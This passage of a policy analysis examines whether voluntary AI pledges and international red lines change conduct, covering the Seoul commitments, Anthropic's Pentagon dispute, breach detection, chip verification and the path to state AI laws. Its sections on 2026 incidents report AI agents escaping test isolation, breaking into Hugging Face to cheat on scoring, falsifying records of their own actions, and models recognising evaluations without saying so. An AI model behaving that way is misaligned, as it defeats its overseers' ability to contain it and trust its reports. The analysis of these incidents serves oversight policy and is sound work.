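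The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Von Stein found the same selection problem among IMF members. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to clarify what they did differently because of it.

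### Who kept the Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has kept the first promise, but can hardly check whether it would keep the second.

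The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the documents just after the deadline and found that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) names Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. xAI had published only a draft, which it promised to finish within three months. The final version appeared in August.

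Four more organisations joined later, making 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 that have published a framework and six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they signed, so the Seoul pledge can have caused at most nine of the 12. But several others, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in the week or so before the deadline, and it is unlikely that they had all planned to publish then anyway. This is probably the best evidence that an unenforced AI pledge has changed what companies do, even if the only change was that they published a document.

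AI companies' safety frameworks are often weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all 12 and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

Little had changed by June 2026. The table, based on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), shows where nine leading companies stood and the overall grades a panel of seven experts gave them.

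| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a safety framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |

The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and at least four of the seven experts had signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, so other graders might have given higher grades. Which companies published documents doesn't depend on the grades. Z.ai had also signed the *Global Call* as an organisation, yet it had not written the document it promised at Seoul two years earlier. xAI had written one but got a lower grade than Z.ai. According to the index, no procedure connects xAI's thresholds to how it decides whether to release a model.

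Companies have a worse record on the harder promise, which is to stop. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. This did not necessarily break the Seoul commitments, because they let each company set its own thresholds.

Companies sometimes hold a model back. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. But according to the index, Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the policy did not require this restriction. The company may have acted out of concern for the public or fear of the consequences for itself, and either motive could have been enough without a pledge.

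### Social scoring and mass surveillance

The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021, when the member states adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. UNESCO helps governments assess their readiness for AI but doesn't inspect them.

Since UNESCO adopted its text, several members have expanded the kind of surveillance it seems to rule out. In April 2023 Iran's police announced they would use cameras in public places to identify women who did not cover their hair. Police in Moscow have used facial recognition in the metro to detain protesters. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated a man's rights by using facial recognition to find and arrest him after a solitary protest in 2019, though that arrest predated the text. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify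 people who attended a banned Pride march.

Each of these governments could reply that it was looking for particular offenders, not watching everybody. The recommendation doesn't define mass surveillance, so nobody can refute that reply from the text. Still, Iran and Hungary introduced these measures after adopting the recommendation, which evidently did not stop them. A few cases can't show how most members behaved, or whether some government quietly dropped a plan because of the recommendation.

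The record on social scoring looks better, but little of that is due to UNESCO's recommendation. China is the usual example, although it never gave every citizen a single national score. Its courts keep a blacklist of people who ignore judgments against them, which can stop them from buying plane or high-speed train tickets. Some cities have run points schemes for residents, mostly using rules that officials apply rather than AI. China's central government began to curb local excesses in December 2020, almost a year before UNESCO's members adopted the recommendation. The European Commission also acted before the adoption, proposing its ban on social scoring in April 2021.

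### Nuclear launch decisions

No public evidence suggests that the United States or China has let software decide to launch a nuclear weapon since Biden and Xi ruled it out in November 2024. But neither country lets the other inspect its command systems, and a secret breach might leave no public evidence.

The agreement also required little of the United States. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon had already promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. That promise was broader than the two presidents' agreement because it also covered the information the president receives.

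China's stated position changed more. In September 2024 China declined to endorse a document on military AI that included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but two months later Xi accepted that principle. Accepting it may not have changed any Chinese plans. Few leaders would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them, so both countries would probably have behaved the same way without a statement.

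The UNESCO text and the nuclear agreement show that rival governments can agree on a limit, but there is little evidence so far that either has changed what governments do.

### Google drops its weapons pledge

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and at least a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, which was worth less than $10 million. It then published AI principles that listed "applications we will not pursue", including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

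At first the pledge seemed to cost Google business. The company withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. But Google also said it lacked some certifications the contract required, so it might have lost anyway.

Google's restraint weakened well before it dropped the pledge. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud and AI services to the Israeli government and military, and in 2024 Google dismissed more than 50 employees after protests against the contract. In 2022 Google won a place on another Pentagon cloud contract. On 4 February 2025 it deleted the whole list of AI applications it had said it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and a colleague wrote that the geopolitical landscape had become more complex and that democracies should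 lead in AI.

In April 2026, about 600 Google employees, many from DeepMind, asked the chief executive not to deepen the company's work with the Pentagon. By the start of May, Google had agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google did not publicly seek firm guarantees. Google says it still supports a consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

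The pledge lasted almost seven years, but Google's employees may have had more to do with that than its wording did. In 2018 they were hard to replace and willing to leave, but by 2024 Google was willing to dismiss protesters. The deletion suggests that the pledge constrained Google somewhat, because a company has little reason to remove a commitment that never restricts it. Yet Google faced no penalty for removing it beyond criticism from staff and campaigners.

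### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon from July 2025, worth up to $200 million. Its terms barred the use of Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it.

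The Pentagon's spokesman said that the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic prohibited and only wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. But the two sides disagreed about a particular practice as well as about who decides how Claude is used. The Decoder reports that Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under foreign-intelligence law, in return for a binding guarantee that commercial data about Americans would be off limits. The Pentagon refused. American agencies can often buy such data legally, so a contract allowing any lawful use could have permitted what Anthropic considers mass surveillance.

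Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to Built In. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never applied to an American firm, and ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days.

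OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks on 28 February, the day after Anthropic's deadline. Critics complained that the deal left room for mass surveillance, and OpenAI soon added a clause against intentionally using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. By May several leading companies, including OpenAI and Google, had agreed to let the military use their models on classified networks for lawful purposes, so the Pentagon kept access to advanced AI despite losing one supplier.

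Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. She permanently blocked the measures that reached beyond the disputed contract, including the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

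On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

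### What a costly refusal shows

Before February 2026, Anthropic's limits on military use might have been cheap talk. The company then lost a contract by keeping them and exposed itself to a ban that could have driven away many other customers. A company that had adopted the limits only for show would have had good reason to drop them.

The refusal also had benefits for the company, which make it weaker evidence of sincerity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Amodei's stance had won support from his employees and could attract idealistic engineers as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or posing, and that a sincere company would refuse 90 per cent of the time. If a posing company would refuse only 5 per cent of the time, a refusal raises the chance of sincerity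 to about 95 per cent. If good publicity would lead a posing company to refuse 30 per cent of the time, the chance rises only to 75 per cent.

Anthropic couldn't have known in February that a court would block much of the ban, so it risked more than it has lost so far. Its refusal is therefore fairly strong evidence that it cared about these two limits, or about its reputation for keeping them. The difference may not matter much to a customer or a rival, since either motive makes the company more likely to refuse again.

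The same evidence is a poor guide to whether the company will keep its other promises. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. It was willing to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, but not to promise that it would stop while its competitors carried on. If it had paused, it might have lost its place among the leading developers. Both decisions are consistent with a company that keeps its principles unless it would lose too much by doing so.

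Anthropic also did not need an international declaration to hold its position. Its limits were in a contract and it controlled the product, so it could refuse to supply Claude on other terms. It might have done the same if no government had signed a text about surveillance or autonomous weapons. Campaigners want governments to enforce red lines against companies, but in this case a government penalised Anthropic for keeping its own. Other developers may conclude that it is safer not to set such limits.

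The refusal may still have influenced OpenAI. After the dispute drew attention to domestic surveillance, OpenAI's critics knew what to look for in its contract, and the company added a limit that resembled Anthropic's. McAdams would expect a publicly stated rule to work in roughly this way, but OpenAI also faced angry customers and staff, and their pressure might have led it to add the limit even without Anthropic's example.

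Anthropic's limits are also narrow. They cover mass surveillance of Americans but not of people elsewhere, and Anthropic objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's models are too unreliable, so it could drop this objection as they improve. On 28 February, a strike during the American campaign against Iran hit a school in Minab and reportedly killed around 120 children. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied press reports linking Claude to the targeting. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the model, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

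## Whether a breach would be noticed

Anthropic's chief executive didn't know how the American military had used Claude in Iran, even though the company had set limits on such use. Foreign governments and the public usually know even less about what happens inside an army or an AI laboratory. This is a problem for unenforced red lines because they depend on informal penalties, such as criticising a government or refusing to buy from a company. People can impose these penalties without a treaty body, but only if they learn of the breach.

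### Reputation, reciprocity and retaliation

In *How International Law Works* (2008), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman argued that states can have good reason to keep agreements that no court enforces, because a breach hurts them through reputation, reciprocity and retaliation. A state that breaks its word loses some of its reputation for keeping promises, so others demand more from it in the next negotiation or refuse to deal with it. In reciprocity, the other parties stop complying too, because their restraint no longer gets them anything. In retaliation, they punish the offender even though this also hurts them, for example with trade sanctions that harm their own exporters.

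Reciprocity is a dangerous penalty for some AI red lines. If one developer risks losing control of a system and its rival responds by taking the same risk, everyone else is worse off. Reputation and retaliation don't have this drawback, but both depend on someone knowing about the breach.

Suppose a developer gains 10 by crossing a line and loses 30 if it is caught. If people notice 60 per cent of breaches and can always identify the culprit, the developer's expected loss is 18, so it keeps to the line. If they can identify the culprit only half the time, the chance of being caught falls to 30 per cent and the expected loss to 9. The developer then gains by crossing, unless the loss from being caught exceeds about 33. At a 5 per cent chance of being caught, that loss would have to exceed 200.

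This reasoning fits deliberate breaches best, but a model can also do something forbidden that nobody at the company wanted. Even then, the company chose how much to spend on containing and monitoring the model, and it will probably spend less if it expects accidents to stay hidden. If outsiders punish only the accidents they hear about, the company also has a reason not to look for accidents.

### Which breaches people can see

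Breaches are easiest to see when a system deals with the public. A person who can't buy a train ticket because of a social score knows something has happened. In December 2025 users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it would turn photographs of real people into sexual images. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* recounts that governments reacted within days, and that Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot. But xAI then blocked such images only where they were illegal, and no government could stop them beyond its own borders.

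States can hide their own uses of AI for much longer. The US National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for more than a decade before Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave journalists documents about it in 2013. Satellite photos of missile silos can't show whether a person or a program would decide to launch. Outsiders may not be able to tell even after a weapon is used openly. In 2021 UN investigators suggested that a drone had attacked fighters in Libya without an operator's control, but experts still disagree about whether it did, because the same aircraft can fly with or without an operator.

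Many proposed red lines concern how a model behaves inside the company building it. Evidence of a breach is mostly in that company's records, and events in 2026 showed that it can stay there for a long time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It meant to keep the agents, copies of the models that act on their own, isolated from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models, mostly to try to cheat on the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to autonomous AI agents but said the company didn't know which model had powered them.

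OpenAI's own security alert came three days later. Its staff made the connection to the break-in on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) admitted its role the next day. The public already knew about the break-in by then, so OpenAI's only choice was whether to admit its role.

According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet and using an improvised message board in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the board or grasp what the agents' messages meant, and testing resumed. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. It also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but hadn't switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day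 before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's reputation suffered quickly once the public knew who was responsible. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) appeared three days after the admission, and OpenAI told reporters it would publish a technical report. It had already promised to share its findings, so the pressure may have affected how much it published more than whether it did.

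OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators studied, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. These attempts were crude and easy to spot, and the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But an inspector relying on such records would have to allow for more skilful attempts.

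According to METR's report, reposted by the research blog beSpacific (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They were unpaid and studied how the agents behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards and of its own investigation, so they couldn't examine why the signs in May had led to so little. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to these terms and wanted lawmakers to require investigations after severe incidents, with access like that of the US agency that investigates air crashes.

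California's attorney general has legal powers to demand information. The state alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that every major laboratory faced the same problem. If the allegation is true, the state didn't get a full account from OpenAI even with a subpoena.

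### What Anthropic found in its own records

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, and that they included a fourth case, from January. Anthropic had not noticed that case for about seven months, and found it only because it was preparing to share its records.

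Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, and Anthropic found no other case as serious. No team of people could have read that many transcripts, so the company had to rely on one of its own models to judge the others.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described other cases, such as models getting around restrictions on data and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the harm minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the four earlier cases. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

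IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic's disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems. A voluntary report can therefore lead a government to act. But Anthropic decided what to search for and what to publish, and it left the affected organisations unnamed, partly at their request. A less careful company might not have searched at all, and its public record would have seemed cleaner.

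Developers responded to the summer's incidents largely by restricting what their agents could access. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what the models can do, and that nobody can contain one they can't detect.

### Models that suspect a test

Companies and governments also look for forbidden behaviour by testing models before release. This works less well if a model can tell a test from real use and behaves better when it thinks someone is checking. In one British government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found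 in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

Models that suspect they are being tested don't necessarily disclose it. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites the institute's earlier tests, in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified slightly fewer evaluations but disclosed this in 11 per cent of interactions.

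A model's awareness of being tested can also change its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed this awareness and less common when they added it.

In an extreme case, a model might misbehave only when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects one in 96 per cent of runs and misbehaves in 1 per cent of all runs, it misbehaves in a quarter of the runs where it suspects nothing. If it suspects a test in only half of the runs, the same result implies a rate of 2 per cent when it suspects nothing. A developer could honestly report the 1 per cent in both cases, and outsiders couldn't tell from that figure how much worse the model might be in use.

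Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave well, however. OpenAI's agents knew they were in an evaluation, and Greenblatt reports that their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so they could cheat. In Anthropic's four cases, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access but was connected to real systems. Believing that nothing was real may have made it less careful. A model might also suspect a test during ordinary use and behave as well there as it does in tests. Good test results are therefore weak evidence that a model would keep to a red line, although a serious failure still shows that it can cross one.

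Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers. They could then look for signs that the model recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. Developers would have to grant that access, and the Paris declaration provides for outside evaluation only where appropriate.

### What inspectors could check

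*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) both study how rival states could check each other's AI development, and both focus on specialised chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, and few companies can make them, so inspectors could in principle track where they go.

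According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors need to confirm both that a data centre is doing the work its owner declares and that nobody is doing forbidden work on undeclared chips. The table combines what the two studies say about the main methods of checking.

| Method | How soon | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visit data centres, count chips, install cameras | At once, if the host agrees | Smuggled or hidden chips |
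| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | With little preparation | Loyal staff may keep quiet or lie |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |
| Devices that monitor data passing between chips | Under two years to design and test one version | Nobody has tested them against a determined state |
| Power sensors, with inspectors re-running samples of the work | After more research | Needs a computing centre that both sides trust |
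| Security features built into chips | After more research | Chips may need replacing, and suppliers may be untrustworthy |

Scher and Thiergart think states could verify many kinds of agreement even if they had to do it soon, provided they were willing to open their data centres. Physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues think six largely independent layers of checks could eventually make states confident in one another's compliance, but warn that a cheat could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also want safeguards against inspectors stealing secrets or gaining too much power.

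A state could still try to hide a forbidden training run by splitting it among many small data centres, and better algorithms may reduce the number of chips the run needs. Researchers can't yet reliably measure many of the properties that matter for safety, so inspectors might confirm that a model scored below an agreed threshold without anyone knowing whether the threshold kept people safe.

These methods are much better suited to a limit on training very powerful models than to other red lines. Baker and colleagues consider work that uses thousands of chips for several months. A program that decides when to launch missiles could run on far less computing power, and so could many surveillance systems. Counting chips also would not have exposed what happened at OpenAI in July, when the agents misbehaved during a test the company was running openly on its own computers.

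### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Staff can notice a breach that counting chips would miss, and governments can protect those who report one before any inspectorate exists. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though they can't say how well such programmes would work. A small project whose staff all believe in it may never produce a whistleblower. Even the huge Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden until a scientist defected. Employees of a military or intelligence service also risk prison if they talk, so whistleblowers are more likely to expose companies than states.

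California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. It also requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The deadline runs from discovery, so it wouldn't have shortened the seven months in which Anthropic overlooked its January case. Several of the law's incident categories apply only if somebody was hurt, which would leave out most of the year's incidents.

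The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log all such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. Just Security proposes that national AI safety institutes, including China's counterpart, commit to exchanging information within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crosses a border. It says countries could have such agreements working within months, without a new treaty body. The Paris signatories have so far agreed only that a reporting mechanism is worth exploring.

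Companies will report less if each report brings a lawsuit or bad publicity. American aviation partly addresses this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes to a confidential system, which NASA has run since 1976. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A similar rule for AI could reward developers for searching their records and reporting what they find. It would have to exclude deliberate breaches, and those who commit them have the most reason to stay silent.

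## Whether declarations lead to binding law or replace it

California legislators made legal duties of practices that several companies had adopted voluntarily, so the state can require developers to report some AI incidents. Defenders of unenforced red lines see soft law as a first step and hope governments will often do the same. Critics think a declaration more often takes the place of a law. Showing that a law followed a declaration doesn't prove that the declaration led to it, because the same worries may have produced both.

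### A first step or a rival

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave the standard defence of soft law in 2000. They judged how hard a legal text is by how strongly it obliges the parties, how precise it is, and how far it lets a third party such as a court interpret and apply it. A text becomes softer as it weakens in any of these respects. The Seoul commitments are weak in all three. The agreement between Biden and Xi is fairly precise, but it creates no legal obligation and no outside body interprets it.

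Abbott and Snidal argued that governments often have good reasons to choose soft law. It is easier to negotiate, limits their freedom less, and lets them learn how a rule works before they commit to it. For example, a government that doubts whether tests of self-replication measure anything useful might refuse a treaty based on them but accept a declaration it can revise. Abbott and Snidal thought that soft law could lead to hard law, but also that governments were sometimes better off stopping at soft law.

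Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack argued in 2010 that soft and hard law work well together mainly when states want roughly the same thing. When states disagree about who should bear the burden, they may promote a soft text to weaken a binding one. They studied disputes over food, including the voluntary standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international body. In 1995 the new World Trade Organization began presuming that countries that followed these standards complied with parts of trade law. Codex delegates then fought much harder over the standards. That year they approved limits for growth hormones in beef by only 33 votes to 29.

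If governments resist a declaration more when they expect it to become law, easy agreement may be a sign that none of them expect it to. The Delhi statement was easy to sign, while Russia fought to keep the words "prohibitions and restrictions" out of the Geneva text on autonomous weapons.

The military provisions of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 are a good example of soft law as a first step toward binding law. The signatories deliberately avoided making the Act a treaty. They promised to announce military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops, but other states had no right to inspect them. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold for announcing exercises to 13,000 troops and accepted inspections they couldn't refuse, still without a treaty. A treaty limiting tanks, artillery and other weapons followed in 1990.

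The Final Act provided for regular follow-up meetings, where governments could ask for further commitments. But they got inspections only after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy, so the meetings alone don't explain the result. Russia left the resulting treaty in 2023.

### How a promise gains legal force

A legislature can write a promise into a statute, but a promise can also gain legal force without new legislation. A court deciding whether a developer was negligent could look at the precautions its competitors had promised to take. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios either, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A shared promise could therefore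 help prove what reasonable care requires, but keeping it wouldn't protect a company if the whole industry had promised too little. American courts are often more reluctant to hold a company to its own stricter rules, since that would penalise it for aiming higher.

Consumer law, by contrast, punishes false statements. Since the late 1990s, the US Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that broke their own privacy policies, even where no law required them to have one. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier settlement over misleading privacy promises. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that advertises a safeguard it doesn't use. But a company can lower its legal risk by promising less, or by qualifying its promises with phrases like "where appropriate".

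Governments can also make a voluntary standard a condition of their contracts. The US standards agency NIST published guidance in 2015 on protecting sensitive information, and the Pentagon then required its contractors to follow it by the end of 2017. Governments can use contracts to remove limits too, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic's.

A declaration may contribute to customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. Custom forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that a long series of UN resolutions condemning the use of nuclear weapons hadn't established a customary ban, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. The resolutions on autonomous weapons have far more support, but several states that develop such weapons have voted against them or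 abstained. The resolutions also mostly call for talks, so a vote for them is poor evidence that a state thinks the weapons are already illegal.

### From company policies to statutes

The table shows the main AI laws that resemble earlier declarations. Each EU fine is the higher of the two figures given, and the percentages are of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

| Law | Main duties | Applies from | Maximum fine |
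|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Not to use AI for social scoring and other listed practices | February 2025 | €35 million or 7 per cent |
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect models from theft | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3 per cent |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
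| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's law is the most clearly connected to voluntary promises. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some of them didn't report enough. The law therefore requires large developers to write, publish and follow such a framework. Williams and Freund also describe company frameworks as a foundation for the laws of California, New York and the EU.

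Still, the desire to legislate didn't come from those frameworks. Senator Scott Wiener introduced an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023, the same month Anthropic published the first framework. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul commitments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 was intended to implement their June 2025 report, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The companies' promises probably influenced the law's content more than California's decision to pass one.

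Negotiators settled the main content of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, before the Seoul commitments of May 2024, so those commitments can't have caused the Act's duties for general-purpose models. But the duties are broad, and the Act left the details to a code of practice that experts wrote after Seoul and published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter includes two steps that are also in the Seoul commitments: developers write a safety framework and define the risks they will accept.

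Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but they must obey the AI Act either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused, so Meta must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The code gives companies a relatively predictable way to comply with a binding law, which no purely voluntary declaration can do.

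*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine texts, including the Seoul commitments, the EU code and six state bills. All nine call for a safety framework, risk assessment, measures to reduce risk and publication. CSIS attributes the similarity to "coevolution" rather than to one text causing the rest. The same companies, academics and campaign groups helped write many of the texts. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired the EU code's working group on reducing technical risks. American influence also reached Europe early, since President Biden's executive order of October 2023 appeared while the EU was still negotiating its rules.

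### What legislators took out

Modest promises were the easiest to turn into law. According to CSIS, proposals that resembled existing industry practice passed, while heavier ones failed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise found that state bills after SB 1047 focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over that bill.

SB 53 also has smaller fines than SB 1047, which would have allowed a first fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. A developer counts as large under SB 53 only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so even the smallest large developer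 could pay the maximum fine with less than a day's revenue.

SB 53 briefly included independent audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That was close to a red line, although "unreasonable" was open to interpretation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law. The final law has neither the ban nor the whistleblower protections that an early draft contained.

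Critics can reasonably say that legislators at first required no more than the industry was already doing. In 2026, Illinois went further with a third law, SB 315, which CSIS reports makes independent evaluation compulsory. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are, so one state's stronger rule could affect conduct in other states.

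SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois or Michigan, but the companies that signed the voluntary Paris declaration in November 2026 promised to build that ability. If legislators propose this requirement again, it will be harder for those companies to call it impractical.

### A law that enforces a company's own policy

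These state laws mostly require developers to do what their own policies say. California's law lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside evaluators, but according to the committee's analysis, the law sets no particular standards. A company could comply by explaining why it uses no outside evaluators.

Suppose one company promises to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and to delay any model that fails. Another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If neither tests its next model, the first has broken California's law, while the second can argue that it considered testing and decided against it. Because the law is stricter with the company that promised more, both companies have a reason to promise less.

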